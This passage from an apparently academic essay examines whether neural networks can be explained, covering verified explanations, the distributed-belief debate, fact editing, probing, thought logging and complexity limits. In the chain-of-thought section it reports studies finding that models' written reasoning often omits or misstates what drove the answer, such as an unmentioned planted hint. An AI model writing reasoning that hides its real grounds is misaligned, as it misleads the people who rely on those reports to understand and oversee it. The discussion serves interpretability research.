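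The sizes also depend on how much the other pixels may change. Boumazouza and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs, which is very little if black is 0 and white is 1. They averaged only over images whose category could change within these limits. For the other images, the category stays the same even if every pixel varies within the limit, so the minimal reason is the empty set. An explanation with no premises may prove that the network is stable near the image, but it does not explain why the network chose the category. If we allowed larger changes, the reasons would grow or stay the same, because the guarantee would have to cover a wider range. A reason's size, such as 114 pixels, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range.

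Explanations can be much shorter if they give up the guarantee. *EXP-CAM* (2025) describes a method that keeps only about 1–2% of the pixels in MNIST images, or roughly 8 to 16 pixels, while the network still assigns the same digit with similar confidence. In the same comparison, guaranteed reasons cover large connected regions of the digit. But the 8 to 16 pixels may be enough only against the background used in the reduced image, and the network might assign a different digit if the missing pixels were filled in another way.

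All of this work uses networks much smaller than the mammogram network. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), the difficulty of verification depends mainly on how many activations behave nonlinearly. The larger convolutional network in its experiments has about 230,000 activations, while a ResNet-18 has about 2.3 million for a standard image. Boumazouza and colleagues obtained reasons for a small network of the same family, which they believe are the first for such a complex design, but they note that their bounds become looser as networks get deeper.

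Even if a faster verifier closed the gap, a list of pixels might be the wrong kind of explanation for breast density. The four categories describe how much of the breast is dense and how the dense tissue is spread, so no single spot determines the category. If the network responds to the overall amount of dense tissue, it resembles the unit with 21 inputs. Many different sets of pixels would then guarantee "dense", and changing any one pixel would not change the output. A radiologist would say that most of the tissue is dense, which is one premise about a quantity. To explain the network's output with that premise, we would have to show that the network responds to this quantity rather than to something that accompanied it in the training images.

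## A network storing sixteen facts: can one belief be singled out as a cause?

So far the premises have been weights and pixels. We explain what a person did by citing beliefs, rather than nerve cells or spots of light. For example, a radiologist called the tissue dense because she believed that most of it was dense. Such beliefs are few, each fits into a sentence, and we attribute them one at a time. If a network contained something like beliefs, we could explain its outputs in the same way, however many weights it had.

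Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that one kind of network contains no beliefs of the kind that folk psychology assumes. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. It treats beliefs as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other beliefs and behaviour, a cluster of claims they call propositional modularity. Beliefs are discrete if a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They are interpretable because each has a content that matters to its effects. For example, someone who believes that snow in the mountains delays the train, and then hears that it has snowed there, will typically expect a delay.

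Two examples show what it means for a belief to play a causal role. In the first, Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do so there, and she also wants to talk to her research assistant, who she believes is in. Either reason could have made her go. According to folk psychology, she may have gone only to see the assistant, even though the e-mail would have been reason enough on another day. In the second, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. According to common sense, there is usually a fact about which beliefs he used.

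We don't always lose beliefs strictly one at a time. Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that a man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also stops believing that he unplugged something. Still, many older models of memory fit the everyday picture well. In a semantic network, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, each proposition has its own node. We can delete one node without changing the others, and we can ask whether a particular search of memory reached the node for "Cats have paws".

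### Sixteen facts in 73 numbers

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify sixteen sentences as true or false. Ten are true, such as "Fish have gills", and six are false, such as "Fish have fleas". Each sentence is encoded as sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. "Dogs" is 11000011 and "have fur" is 00001111. The network has 16 input units, four hidden units (units between input and output) and one output unit. Its 73 adjustable numbers are the 64 weights into the hidden units, the four weights into the output unit, and a constant for each hidden and output unit. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two sentences outside the sixteen, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

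The information that dogs have fur is spread across many of the 73 numbers. When the input is that sentence, the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and all four feed the output. The network uses the same units and nearly the same weights for the other fifteen sentences, so each weight helps to store many facts. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition played a causal role in a given output.

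Ramsey and colleagues trained another network from scratch, Network B, on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the node that stores the added fact. Networks A and B differ in many places, but none of the differences corresponds to the fact about eggs. Countless other networks could store the fact that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues say that these would have nothing in common that we could describe in terms of weights and units. A science of such networks could not make the generalisations that folk psychology makes about everyone who believes that dogs have fur.

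The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks. Training the same design twice on the same sentences, from different starting weights, would normally produce different final weights, so much of the difference between A and B may be unrelated to the added fact about eggs. Teaching the trained Network A that one new fact and recording what changed would have been a more informative test. Some sharing was also inevitable, because four hidden units are too few for each of the ten true sentences to have its own. Ramsey and colleagues call their networks tiny toys, built to illustrate distributed storage. The networks do illustrate it, but they cannot show that larger networks must store facts in this way.

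The published codes also allow a kind of explanation that Ramsey and colleagues do not discuss. Every property of dogs and cats (fur, paws, fleas and legs) has a code with at least four 1s. Every property of fish (scales, fins, gills and eggs) has a code with two or three. The third digit of the input is 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats. A single rule therefore classifies all seventeen sentences correctly. A sentence about fish is true if the property's code has fewer than four 1s, and a sentence about dogs or cats is true if the code has four or more.

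Two hidden units that are either on or off can carry out this rule. Let *s* be the number of 1s in the property's code and *d* the third digit. One unit is on when *s* − 10*d* is at least 4, which happens only for dogs and cats with the right sort of property for them. The other is on when 10*d* − *s* is at least 7, which happens only for fish with the right sort of property for fish. The output is "true" if either unit is on. This network also gives the right answers about whether cats have legs and whether they have scales.

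We can't tell from the published results whether Network A follows the rule, since its four units may have picked up other regularities in the codes. But the two-unit network shows that a network can be explained even if it has no separate beliefs. It doesn't store any fact separately, and deleting its first unit would wipe out all seven truths about dogs and cats. Yet we can explain that it outputs "true" for "Dogs have fur" because dogs are not fish and fur has the kind of code that goes with dogs and cats. Anyone can follow that explanation, and it doesn't cite a belief that dogs have fur.

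Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory works like these networks, and the networks describe our psychology and not just the hardware underneath it, then nothing in us matches what folk psychology says about beliefs. They conclude that beliefs would then not exist, any more than phlogiston does (the substance that chemists once thought burning things give off). Philosophers call the view that beliefs don't exist eliminativism. The paper takes no position on whether human memory does work like this. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, a later reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich came to doubt that such a mismatch would show that there are no beliefs, because folk psychology may simply be wrong about them. He thought it likely that the eliminativist thesis is neither true nor false. Explaining a network doesn't require settling that dispute, because the difficulty of finding the responsible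 belief remains either way.

### Looking for the belief elsewhere

One reply to Ramsey and colleagues is that they should have looked for beliefs in the network's activations. Each sentence produces its own pattern of activation across the four hidden units, so perhaps the pattern 21, 75, 73, 12 is the network's belief that dogs have fur. They answer that these patterns are too brief to be beliefs. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have thought about it today until now, whereas a network has at most one pattern at a time.

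One could then say that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, much as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last, but they deny that these dispositions are separate, because the same weights underlie all of them. If Clouseau's memory worked like Network A, it would make no sense to say that his disposition about the train was active while his disposition about the hotel was not.

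This seems right about Network A, but the requirement that beliefs last matters much less if we want to explain a single output, because we only need what was active when the network produced it. A large pattern of activation can also have parts. A language model that processes a paragraph about both the hotel and the train has activations for all of its words at once, so it may well represent both facts together. The parts of the pattern may or may not match things we would call beliefs. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, held that the numbers in such networks stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use.

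Clark proposed that we can identify a belief as a cause without locating it. On his view, as Stich reports it, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose you see a car crash and dial 999. You wouldn't have dialled if you hadn't believed there had been a crash, but you would have dialled even if you hadn't believed that cats have fur. We can therefore say that the belief about the crash caused the call, however thoroughly your brain mixes the two beliefs.

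Stich replies with a case in which Inspector Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train would then not count as a cause, even though it was the only belief that led to his conclusion. This is the same problem as the back-up switch, and Stich thinks such cases are common because people often have several beliefs that would lead to the same conclusion. Removing both beliefs would show that the pair mattered, but not which one Clouseau used.

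The test is also harder to apply to networks. We can easily imagine a person without one belief, but to test Network A we would have to remove one fact and leave the rest unchanged, and the dispute is about whether anyone can do that.

### Separate causes without separate parts

Egan objects to a different step in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues argue that because no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, the representation of it plays no causal role. This follows only if a representation must be a separate part to cause anything, and Egan finds no argument for that. She compares the case to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as one item with a distinct effect, although its chemical structure may be an arbitrary collection from the viewpoint of biochemistry, with no distinct biochemical role. Nobody concludes that the gene does not cause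 the disease. In the same way, a belief could be a distinct cause in psychology even if it consists of untidily scattered weights.

Egan is right that the inference fails, but she aims to protect folk psychology, which takes less than explaining an output. To explain a network's output by one of its beliefs, we would need a way to tell which belief caused it, just as geneticists can tell which gene a patient carries. Knowing that one of the beliefs could have caused the output doesn't tell us which one did.

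Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, tried to show that one belief can be singled out as a cause in such a network. They take the argument against this to rest on the idea that if one set of units and connections encodes several representations, activating any of them activates all. Their counterexample, as Egan describes it, is a very simple network in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though it is stored in a distributed way. Defenders of the argument reply that no feature of this network is both truly distributed and able to act separately.

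We can add to the two-unit network a third hidden unit that comes on only for the exact code of "Dogs have fur" and drives the output to "false". The network then stores this mistake separately from its other facts, and deleting the new unit restores the old answer. One network can therefore store most of its facts jointly and an exception separately, so we have to examine the trained weights to learn which facts are stored which way. The example doesn't refute Ramsey and colleagues, because their argument is restricted to distributed storage and the exception is separate precisely because it is not distributed.

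Ramsey and colleagues more or less accept this. They admit that they cannot prove their networks have no hidden system of separate encodings, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They ask only that critics give some reason to expect one. That was a fair demand in 1990, and critics had few tools to meet it.

### Editing one fact in a language model

People affected by a network's decisions ask much the same question that people ordinarily ask about Clouseau. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a network has given her a credit score of 550. The network has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. Lucie points to a number in the middle, 13,483, and asks what it means. The bank tells her it means nothing by itself, so she asks which fact about her was responsible: her low income, her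 late card payments, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each item enters the calculation, but not how the network weighs it.

Language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text, produce sentences, so researchers can check whether a model treats a given sentence as true and then try to change that. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the best-known attempt, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, using GPT-J. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model continues with "Paris". The researchers recorded the model's activations as it did this. They then ran it again and corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris". Finally, they restored the original activations in the corrupted run, one place at a time, and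 measured how far each change brought back the answer.

In this procedure, called causal tracing, the last step before the output mattered most, as expected, since the model has already worked out the answer by then. Apart from that step, certain activations in the middle layers made the most difference. The researchers took this as a sign of where the model stores the fact, and changed the weights in the relevant middle layer until the model answered "Rome". The edited model also gave some other answers that fit the new location. For instance, when asked how to see the Eiffel Tower, it advised flying to Rome.

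This appears to be what Ramsey and colleagues said could not be done with distributed networks. Someone replaced a single belief in a large trained network with another, and the new belief had sensible consequences. But there are two reasons for doubt.

A successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the original fact. Imagine a parcel that passes through three sorting offices, the first of which writes the address on it. A clerk at the third office can redirect the parcel with a new label, even though the original address came from the first. A model passes information through its layers in a similar way. Tracing finds places where restoring the activations brings back the old answer, and editing finds places where changing the weights produces a new one. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that these places often differ, since where a fact seems to be located doesn't predict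 where editing works. A successful edit can still be useful, and it still shows that the altered weights can influence the answer.

The other doubt is about what the edit changes. A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would name it if asked about towers in Rome. Chalmers reports that the edit tends to work in one direction only. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Facts in these models also seem to depend more on words than on concepts, so the model handles "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately. He concludes that the method does not seem to reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

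These failures count against calling the edited item a belief about the tower. It behaves more like a habit of continuing certain phrases in a certain way. However, folk psychology doesn't require perfect consistency. Ramsey and colleagues note that when Henry learns that the keys are in the refrigerator, he may not come to believe that they aren't in his jacket, and he may go on searching the bedroom. To assess an edit, we would want to know how many related answers change as they should and how many unrelated ones stay the same. An edit that also made the network place the Louvre in Rome would fail for the opposite reason, because it wouldn't be discrete enough.

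### Logging what a system believes

Editing deals with one fact that the researcher chose in advance. Chalmers proposes a much larger goal, propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as what it takes to be true, what it aims at, and how probable it thinks something is. He argues that a list of active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents a war as having broken out differs greatly from one that has a war as its goal.

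Some people deny that AI systems have beliefs because they deny that these systems have minds. Chalmers sidesteps this objection with what he calls generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He also thinks we can explain a system in terms of beliefs and desires even if it is not built around them, though he refers readers to Ramsey, Stich and a co-author for the opposite view.

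His concrete challenge is thought logging, in which a second system would take in the facts about a network's computation and write out the network's attitudes as they change. In his example, a log for a chess program records the goal of winning the game, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log may be impossible, because anything that believes a proposition p arguably also believes "p or q" for endlessly many other propositions q. So the log would have to include only the attitudes active at the time, or the most significant ones.

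A list of active attitudes would still not show which of them led to the output. For example, a thought log for Clouseau could include his beliefs about both the hotel and the train, even if he used only one of them. Chalmers mentions an extension he calls reason logging, which would add a link from one attitude to another whenever the first played a substantial role in forming the second. Explaining an output by its premises requires these links, but Ramsey and colleagues deny that a distributed network can have them.

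Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what an activation represents. One is information, meaning that the activation correlates with some state of the world. The other is use, meaning that it drives behaviour suited to that state. Causal tracing relies almost wholly on use. Probing starts from information, by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a fact off a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information.

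A probe can succeed even when the network never uses what the probe reads. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this with throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out from the ripples the word they spelled, but the pond does not represent the word. They argue that researchers must intervene on the activations to learn whether the information plays a causal role.

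Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on the board game Othello. According to Chalmers, they trained probes to identify from the network's activations which tile lay on which square. They then altered the activations so that the probe's output for one square changed from black to white, and the network's moves became more appropriate to a board with a white tile there.

This is better evidence against Ramsey and colleagues than the Eiffel Tower edit. It has the three ingredients of propositional modularity: the researchers altered one proposition about the board, they could say what it meant, and the change affected what the network did. To be sure that the item is discrete, we would also want to check that the readings for the other squares stayed the same. The result also concerns activations during one game rather than lasting knowledge stored in weights, so Ramsey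 and colleagues could accept it and still say that a network's standing beliefs are inseparable. But if we want to know why the network made this move, it is natural to look at what it represented about this board.

Othello also makes the work unusually easy, because everyone can see where each tile is. To train a probe, researchers need many cases in which they already know whether the proposition is true, and they often lack such cases outside games and invented miniature worlds. They also generally need a new probe for each proposition. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) reduced this need somewhat by probing separately for names, for countries, and for which name the model had bound to which country. They could then read off propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy without training a probe for each pair. Chalmers calls the method suggestive but highly regimented. Sparse autoencoders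 are more open-ended, because they produce long lists of features that nobody specified in advance, but he finds them better suited to concepts than to whole propositions. The published methods mostly deal with something like belief, and can so far do little to identify goals and probabilities.

Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better than a log of attitudes would, and he does not claim that the log would be the only right explanation. But he says that a description of the algorithm may be too hard for people to follow, may miss generalisations, and may not explain why the system did what it did. He gives up the demand for a single right set of items so that the explanation can use items people understand.

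### Written reasoning as a set of premises

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If these steps were the real reasons for the answer, much of the difficulty of explaining it would disappear, because the steps are sentences in ordinary language that a reader can check one by one. Chalmers notes that a chain of thought comes already interpreted, and that at best it could serve as a thought log that the model writes for itself.

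The written steps can also affect the answer, because the text a model has written becomes part of the input for the next word. Researchers can therefore intervene on a single premise by deleting a sentence from the chain, or replacing it with its opposite, and letting the model continue. This is far easier than finding the right weights to change. If the answer changes, the sentence made a difference. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the sentence, or it may have had another way to reach the same answer, as Clouseau did.

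Chalmers mainly worries that chains of thought often do not accurately reflect the process that led to the answer. He cites 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which suggests that the written steps often misstate why the model answered as it did. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about models trained to reason at length.

We can test for this by planting a reason. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when we add a remark that a professor favours C. If the difference persists over enough repetitions to rule out chance, we know that the remark caused it. We can then read the model's written steps. If they argue for C entirely from the subject matter and never mention the professor, they have left out the reason the answer changed. The steps might even form a valid deduction from true premises,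 and so pass as a deductive explanation of why C is correct, but they would not explain why the model chose it.

The test can show that a chain omitted something that mattered, but a chain's mention of the professor doesn't prove that the remark had any influence. The test also applies only when the planted reason changes the answer. If the model would have chosen C anyway, we face the same difficulty as with Clouseau's two beliefs.

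Chains of thought are also likely to be incomplete. Each word comes from a full pass through the network, but the text records only the word itself. In a model that doesn't normally reason in writing, an explanation requested afterwards plays no part in producing the answer. Chalmers points out that training a model to report its internal states accurately would be the problem of thought logging again, because we would need an independent way of knowing those states to tell whether the reports were true.

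## Go and chess networks: can what they learned be stated briefly?

A chain of thought records only a small part of what a network computes, and perhaps any brief account of a capable network has to leave out most of what matters. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a network trained on a hard task learns from a complicated world, and that what it learns is as hard to compress as the world is. If so, the fourth step of the argument from opacity is true of such networks, because a short redescription could not be faithful. Board games are a good test of this idea because their rules are simple, anyone can measure how well a program plays, and people have been writing down advice on how to play for centuries.

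### Rules for tic-tac-toe and rules for Go

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet according to Lillicrap and Kording three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set for Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of possible Go games above 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸, or at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ if only reasonably likely games are counted (800 moves with 100 options each). They also describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, meaning that a player who has learned any small number of them could still improve a lot by learning the rest. People have long tried to distil Go into books, but the pair think these attempts have had little success.

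The number of possible games is a poor guide to how much a player needs to know. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 1,000, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The game can be played in more than 10²⁶⁴ ways, but one rule covers them all, which is to leave the opponent a multiple of four stones whenever possible. So the evidence that Go has no such rule is that people have searched for one for a long time without success, not that Go has so many possible games.

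Counting rules doesn't work well either. "Complete your own line if you can, block your opponent's if you must, and otherwise take the centre or, failing that, a corner" sounds like three rules for tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows them can lose. Suppose your opponent starts in a corner and you take the centre. She takes the opposite corner and you take a third. She blocks your diagonal by taking the last corner, which gives her two open lines, and you can stop only one. The recipe needs more clauses, and whether it would still be three rules depends on how much a single rule may contain.

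Lillicrap and Kording argue more broadly that people have to learn many facts one at a time because nobody could derive them from a principle. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. By the estimates Lillicrap and Kording cite, a person knows roughly 30,000 categories of objects and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A network that recognises things as well as people do must store a good deal of this knowledge. In 2019, engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could understand the compressed versions.

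This argument doesn't apply to Go or chess, whose rules fit on a page or two. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so it had no examples from outside the game to memorise. If its knowledge is hard to state briefly, it must be because simple rules have consequences that take an enormous amount of work to find.

David Marr, who studied vision, had drawn a related distinction in a 1977 essay, *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View*. Some problems, such as splitting a sound into its frequencies, have a compact theory of what to compute and why, which leaves the method to be chosen later. Other problems can be solved only by many processes acting at once, whose interaction is "its own simplest description". Marr suggested protein folding as an example, because a simplified theory would have to ignore some of the forces on the molecule, any of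 which might be decisive. He warned that failing to find a compact theory does not mean that there is none.

In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody familiar with the available methods would claim a good understanding of AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players. There is still no short recipe for playing as well as such a program, but people have since found ways to state briefly where these programs fail. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in most of their games. KataGo often fails to detect that a ring-shaped group of its own stones is about to be captured. This weakness, which people have since used to win games themselves, explains some of KataGo's losses but not why it plays so well.

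### Measuring the shortest description

Kolmogorov complexity is an exact measure that can replace the count of rules. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. The first billion digits of pi look patternless, but a short program prints them, so their complexity is low. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string, because a program can include a translator from one language to the other. A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string prints it.

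Most long strings are incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than that. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

A trained network is not a typical string, however, and Kolmogorov complexity is surprisingly low for Go and chess. A program of a few pages could play perfect Go by trying every continuation to the end of the game. It would need longer than the lifetime of the stars to choose its first move, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so perfect Go counts as very simple. AlphaZero's weights are fairly simple too, because its training code, the rules of the game and the starting values of its random-number generators would in principle reproduce them, whether or not that recipe explains them. A program that reproduced a photograph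 classifier's weights this way would also have to contain the training photographs.

So the knowledge in a chess network is compressible in the strict sense, but people lack a description of it that is both short and quick to use.

For other networks, it may be impossible to prove that no short description exists. Gregory Chaitin showed that nobody can prove that a particular string has no description shorter than a given length, once that length is large enough. Imagine a program that goes through all possible proofs from the standard axioms of mathematics until it finds a proof that some string has no description shorter than a billion bits, and then prints that string. The program needs only a few kilobytes, so it would be a short description of the string, which contradicts the proof. If the axioms prove no falsehoods, there can be no such proof. The same reasoning works for any bound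 that is much longer than the search program.

A few kilobytes is about a page or two of text. So even when a network's weights fill several gigabytes, we cannot prove that no program of a few pages would reproduce it. This holds whether the string is the file of weights or a complete table of the network's outputs. The counting argument may make a short program seem unlikely for a network that stores millions of arbitrary facts, but that is a judgement about probability.

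Chaitin's limit applies only when descriptions may take any amount of time to run. We could in principle prove that no program under 1,000 bits prints a given string within a million steps by running every such program for that long, but there are about 10³⁰¹ of them, far too many to run. An explanation is useful only if someone can work through it in a reasonable time, so the relevant question is whether a network has a short description that runs within a time limit. A proof could in principle answer that question, but we have no practical way of finding one.

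### A theorem about completely faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the network performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret the explanation. Their only assumption about interpretability is that an explanation has to be short, since people can read and remember a limited amount. They use Kolmogorov complexity to prove that an explanation cannot be short if the other three conditions hold.

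Let *x* be an input, such as a question, and *y* the right answer. The network gives *y* the probability *Q*(*y*|*x*). Let *L* be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the network responds to *x*, and *C*(*y*|*x*) the length of the shortest program that prints *y* when given *x*. Then

−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L* + 2 log(*L* + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the network, the question or the answer. The quantity −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) measures how badly the network does. It is 0 if the network is certain of the right answer, and 3 bits if it gives that answer a probability of one in eight.

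A coding argument shows why we should expect this. Someone who has the explanation can work out the probability of every possible answer, and can then identify *y* from a code of about −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that prints *y*, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. The logarithm of *L* accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

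"Completely faithful" is a demanding condition, because a fixed program must be able to compute from the explanation, to any precision, the probability the network gives each output. The condition on the task is also demanding, and Suzuki and Wang admit there is little hope of calculating the complexity of a real task. They base their hypothesis that language has no short program on the long failure to generate good text before large models arrived.

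The theorem limits explanations less than its title suggests, because the program that prints *y* never needs to be much longer than *y* itself. Two bits identify the answer of a mammogram classifier with four categories, and nine bits identify the move of a Go program that picks one of 361 points or passes, so in these cases the inequality places no useful limit on the explanation. An answer of 300 words has about 1,700 characters, which most people could read in under two minutes, and the theorem cannot require an explanation of that answer to be much longer. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation covering all inputs must be at least about as long as the one for any single input, but this does not raise the limit.

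The theorem is more useful if we treat a million questions as one long input and their answers as one output. A faithful explanation of a network that gets nearly all the answers right must then be about as long as the shortest program that computes those answers from the questions. This makes Lillicrap and Kording's argument exact. The argument is strong when the answers depend on many arbitrary facts, as with balloons, but it has almost no force for Go, because the shortest program that gives the best moves is exhaustive search, which is short. Suzuki and Wang leave computing time and partly faithful explanations to future work.

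They note that the source code and weights of an openly published model already form a completely faithful explanation, but one that nobody could read through. At one weight a second, the rate used earlier for the mammogram network, reading a small language model with 7 billion weights would take 222 years without sleep. Suzuki and Wang give figures for a faster reader: 238 words a minute and 4.6 characters a word, which at seven bits a character comes to about 4 billion bits a year. If each weight takes eight bits, the model has 56 billion bits, which would take 14 years to read without a break, or 42 years of eight-hour days. This assumes that people can read scrambled characters as fast as ordinary prose, or about 16 weights a second. Remembering the weights would be harder still, since the record for reciting pi, 70,000 digits, is equivalent to only about 29,000 of them.

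### Short descriptions that are nearly right

An explanation can be much shorter if it need not be exact. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, express this trade-off in a standard way. The total length of a description is *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*), where *L*(*M*) is the length of a model and *L*(*D*|*M*) is the length of what must be added to recover the data exactly. Kepler's three laws are a short model of Tycho Brahe's records of the planets, and they leave little to add. A book of Go proverbs is also short, but the list of positions in which the proverbs recommend the wrong move would be enormous. An exact description of a Go program must include that list, though a student may be content with the book alone.

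How good a set of rules is depends on what it is used for. Rules that pick the same move as a strong program in nine positions out of ten would be excellent for predicting the program's moves. But someone who plays by them might be far weaker than the program, because in a game with 100 moves a side the rules would pick a different move about ten times, and one bad move can lose the game.

A short description can also be harder to understand than a long one. Queloz and Beckmann give an example from logic, where "and", "or", "not" and "if" can all be defined using one connective that means "not both", and the usual system can be derived from a single axiom. This version has far fewer basic elements than textbook logic, but ordinary arguments written in it are long and almost unreadable. They suggest that human understanding takes the form of simple principles partly because people have to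 demonstrate what they know and teach it to others. Training for accuracy alone creates no such pressure, so a network may capture the structure of its subject in a form that suits no reader. If networks had been under pressure to teach, they might have learned something shorter, but they might also have played worse.

### How many parts are too many?

Ratti and López-Rubio (2018), in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, argue that a mechanism with too many parts explains nothing. They write about explanations in biology, such as those of tumours, rather than explanations of networks. A good mechanistic explanation, in their view, works like a recipe. For example, some bacteria have one enzyme that cuts the DNA of invading viruses and another that marks the bacterium's own DNA to protect it from the first. Anyone who knows this can predict that blocking the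 second enzyme will make the bacterium destroy its own DNA. Ratti and López-Rubio call a model intelligible if people can use it in this way to plan interventions, and they hold that an unintelligible model cannot become an explanation.

Ratti and López-Rubio then appeal to Mary Hegarty's experiments on how people reason about diagrams of machines. People work out the motion of one component at a time and have to remember the earlier results, which fade as they go on. With hundreds of components, nobody could foresee what changing one would do to all the others. They apply this to PARADIGM, a program that infers which genetic pathways a cancer has disrupted. It may predict better as biologists add more genes and interactions, but the model becomes harder to follow. In a later paper, which *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* quotes, López-Rubio and Ratti concluded that biologists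 who want the best performance "cannot even in principle" give full mechanistic explanations.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it, because working memory only limits what a person can do at one time, and people get round that limit by grouping parts. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until one sees CIA, FBI and NSA in them. No engineer can foresee what every transistor in a computer does, but engineers understand computers by thinking about memory and processors. Whether a network with millions of parts is intelligible in Ratti and López-Rubio's sense therefore depends on whether its parts form groups with functions of their own, and the argument succeeds if they don't.

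*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that grouping can also slow people down. Participants used sets of rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In the experiments on length, which used sets of two, five or ten lines, each extra line added about one second to the time people needed to answer correctly. In other experiments, each additional concept added about six seconds, and people were slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

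These experiments don't show a length at which understanding suddenly fails, but ten lines is far fewer than the hundreds of components that worry Ratti and López-Rubio. The participants were also new to each concept and used it for only a few minutes, whereas a chess player who has spent years with the idea of a pinned piece no longer needs to look up the definition.

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which property of networks makes them opaque. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights came from the training data. To test a property of networks, he adds it to a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree, and sees whether the model becomes opaque.

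Of the five properties tested, three produce neither kind of opacity. Small decision trees are nonlinear but easy to follow, and a condition like "taller than six feet" uses a continuous quantity but is easy to understand. Internal variables without a given meaning don't make a model opaque either, as long as there are few of them and they combine few inputs. Only size makes a model inference-opaque, because nobody can follow a tree with a million branches. Training-opacity comes from learning in small batches whose order affects the result. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque if thousands of examples adjusted those weights in an order that nobody recorded.

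Søgaard admits that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity, though he knows of no small model that has it. But "size" can't just mean the number of weights, because the earlier unit with 21 equal weights would be just as easy to explain if it had a million of them. If we count those million as one weight copied many times, then size means the length of the shortest description that people can use, and calling a network large in this sense just asserts the fourth step of the argument.

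### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

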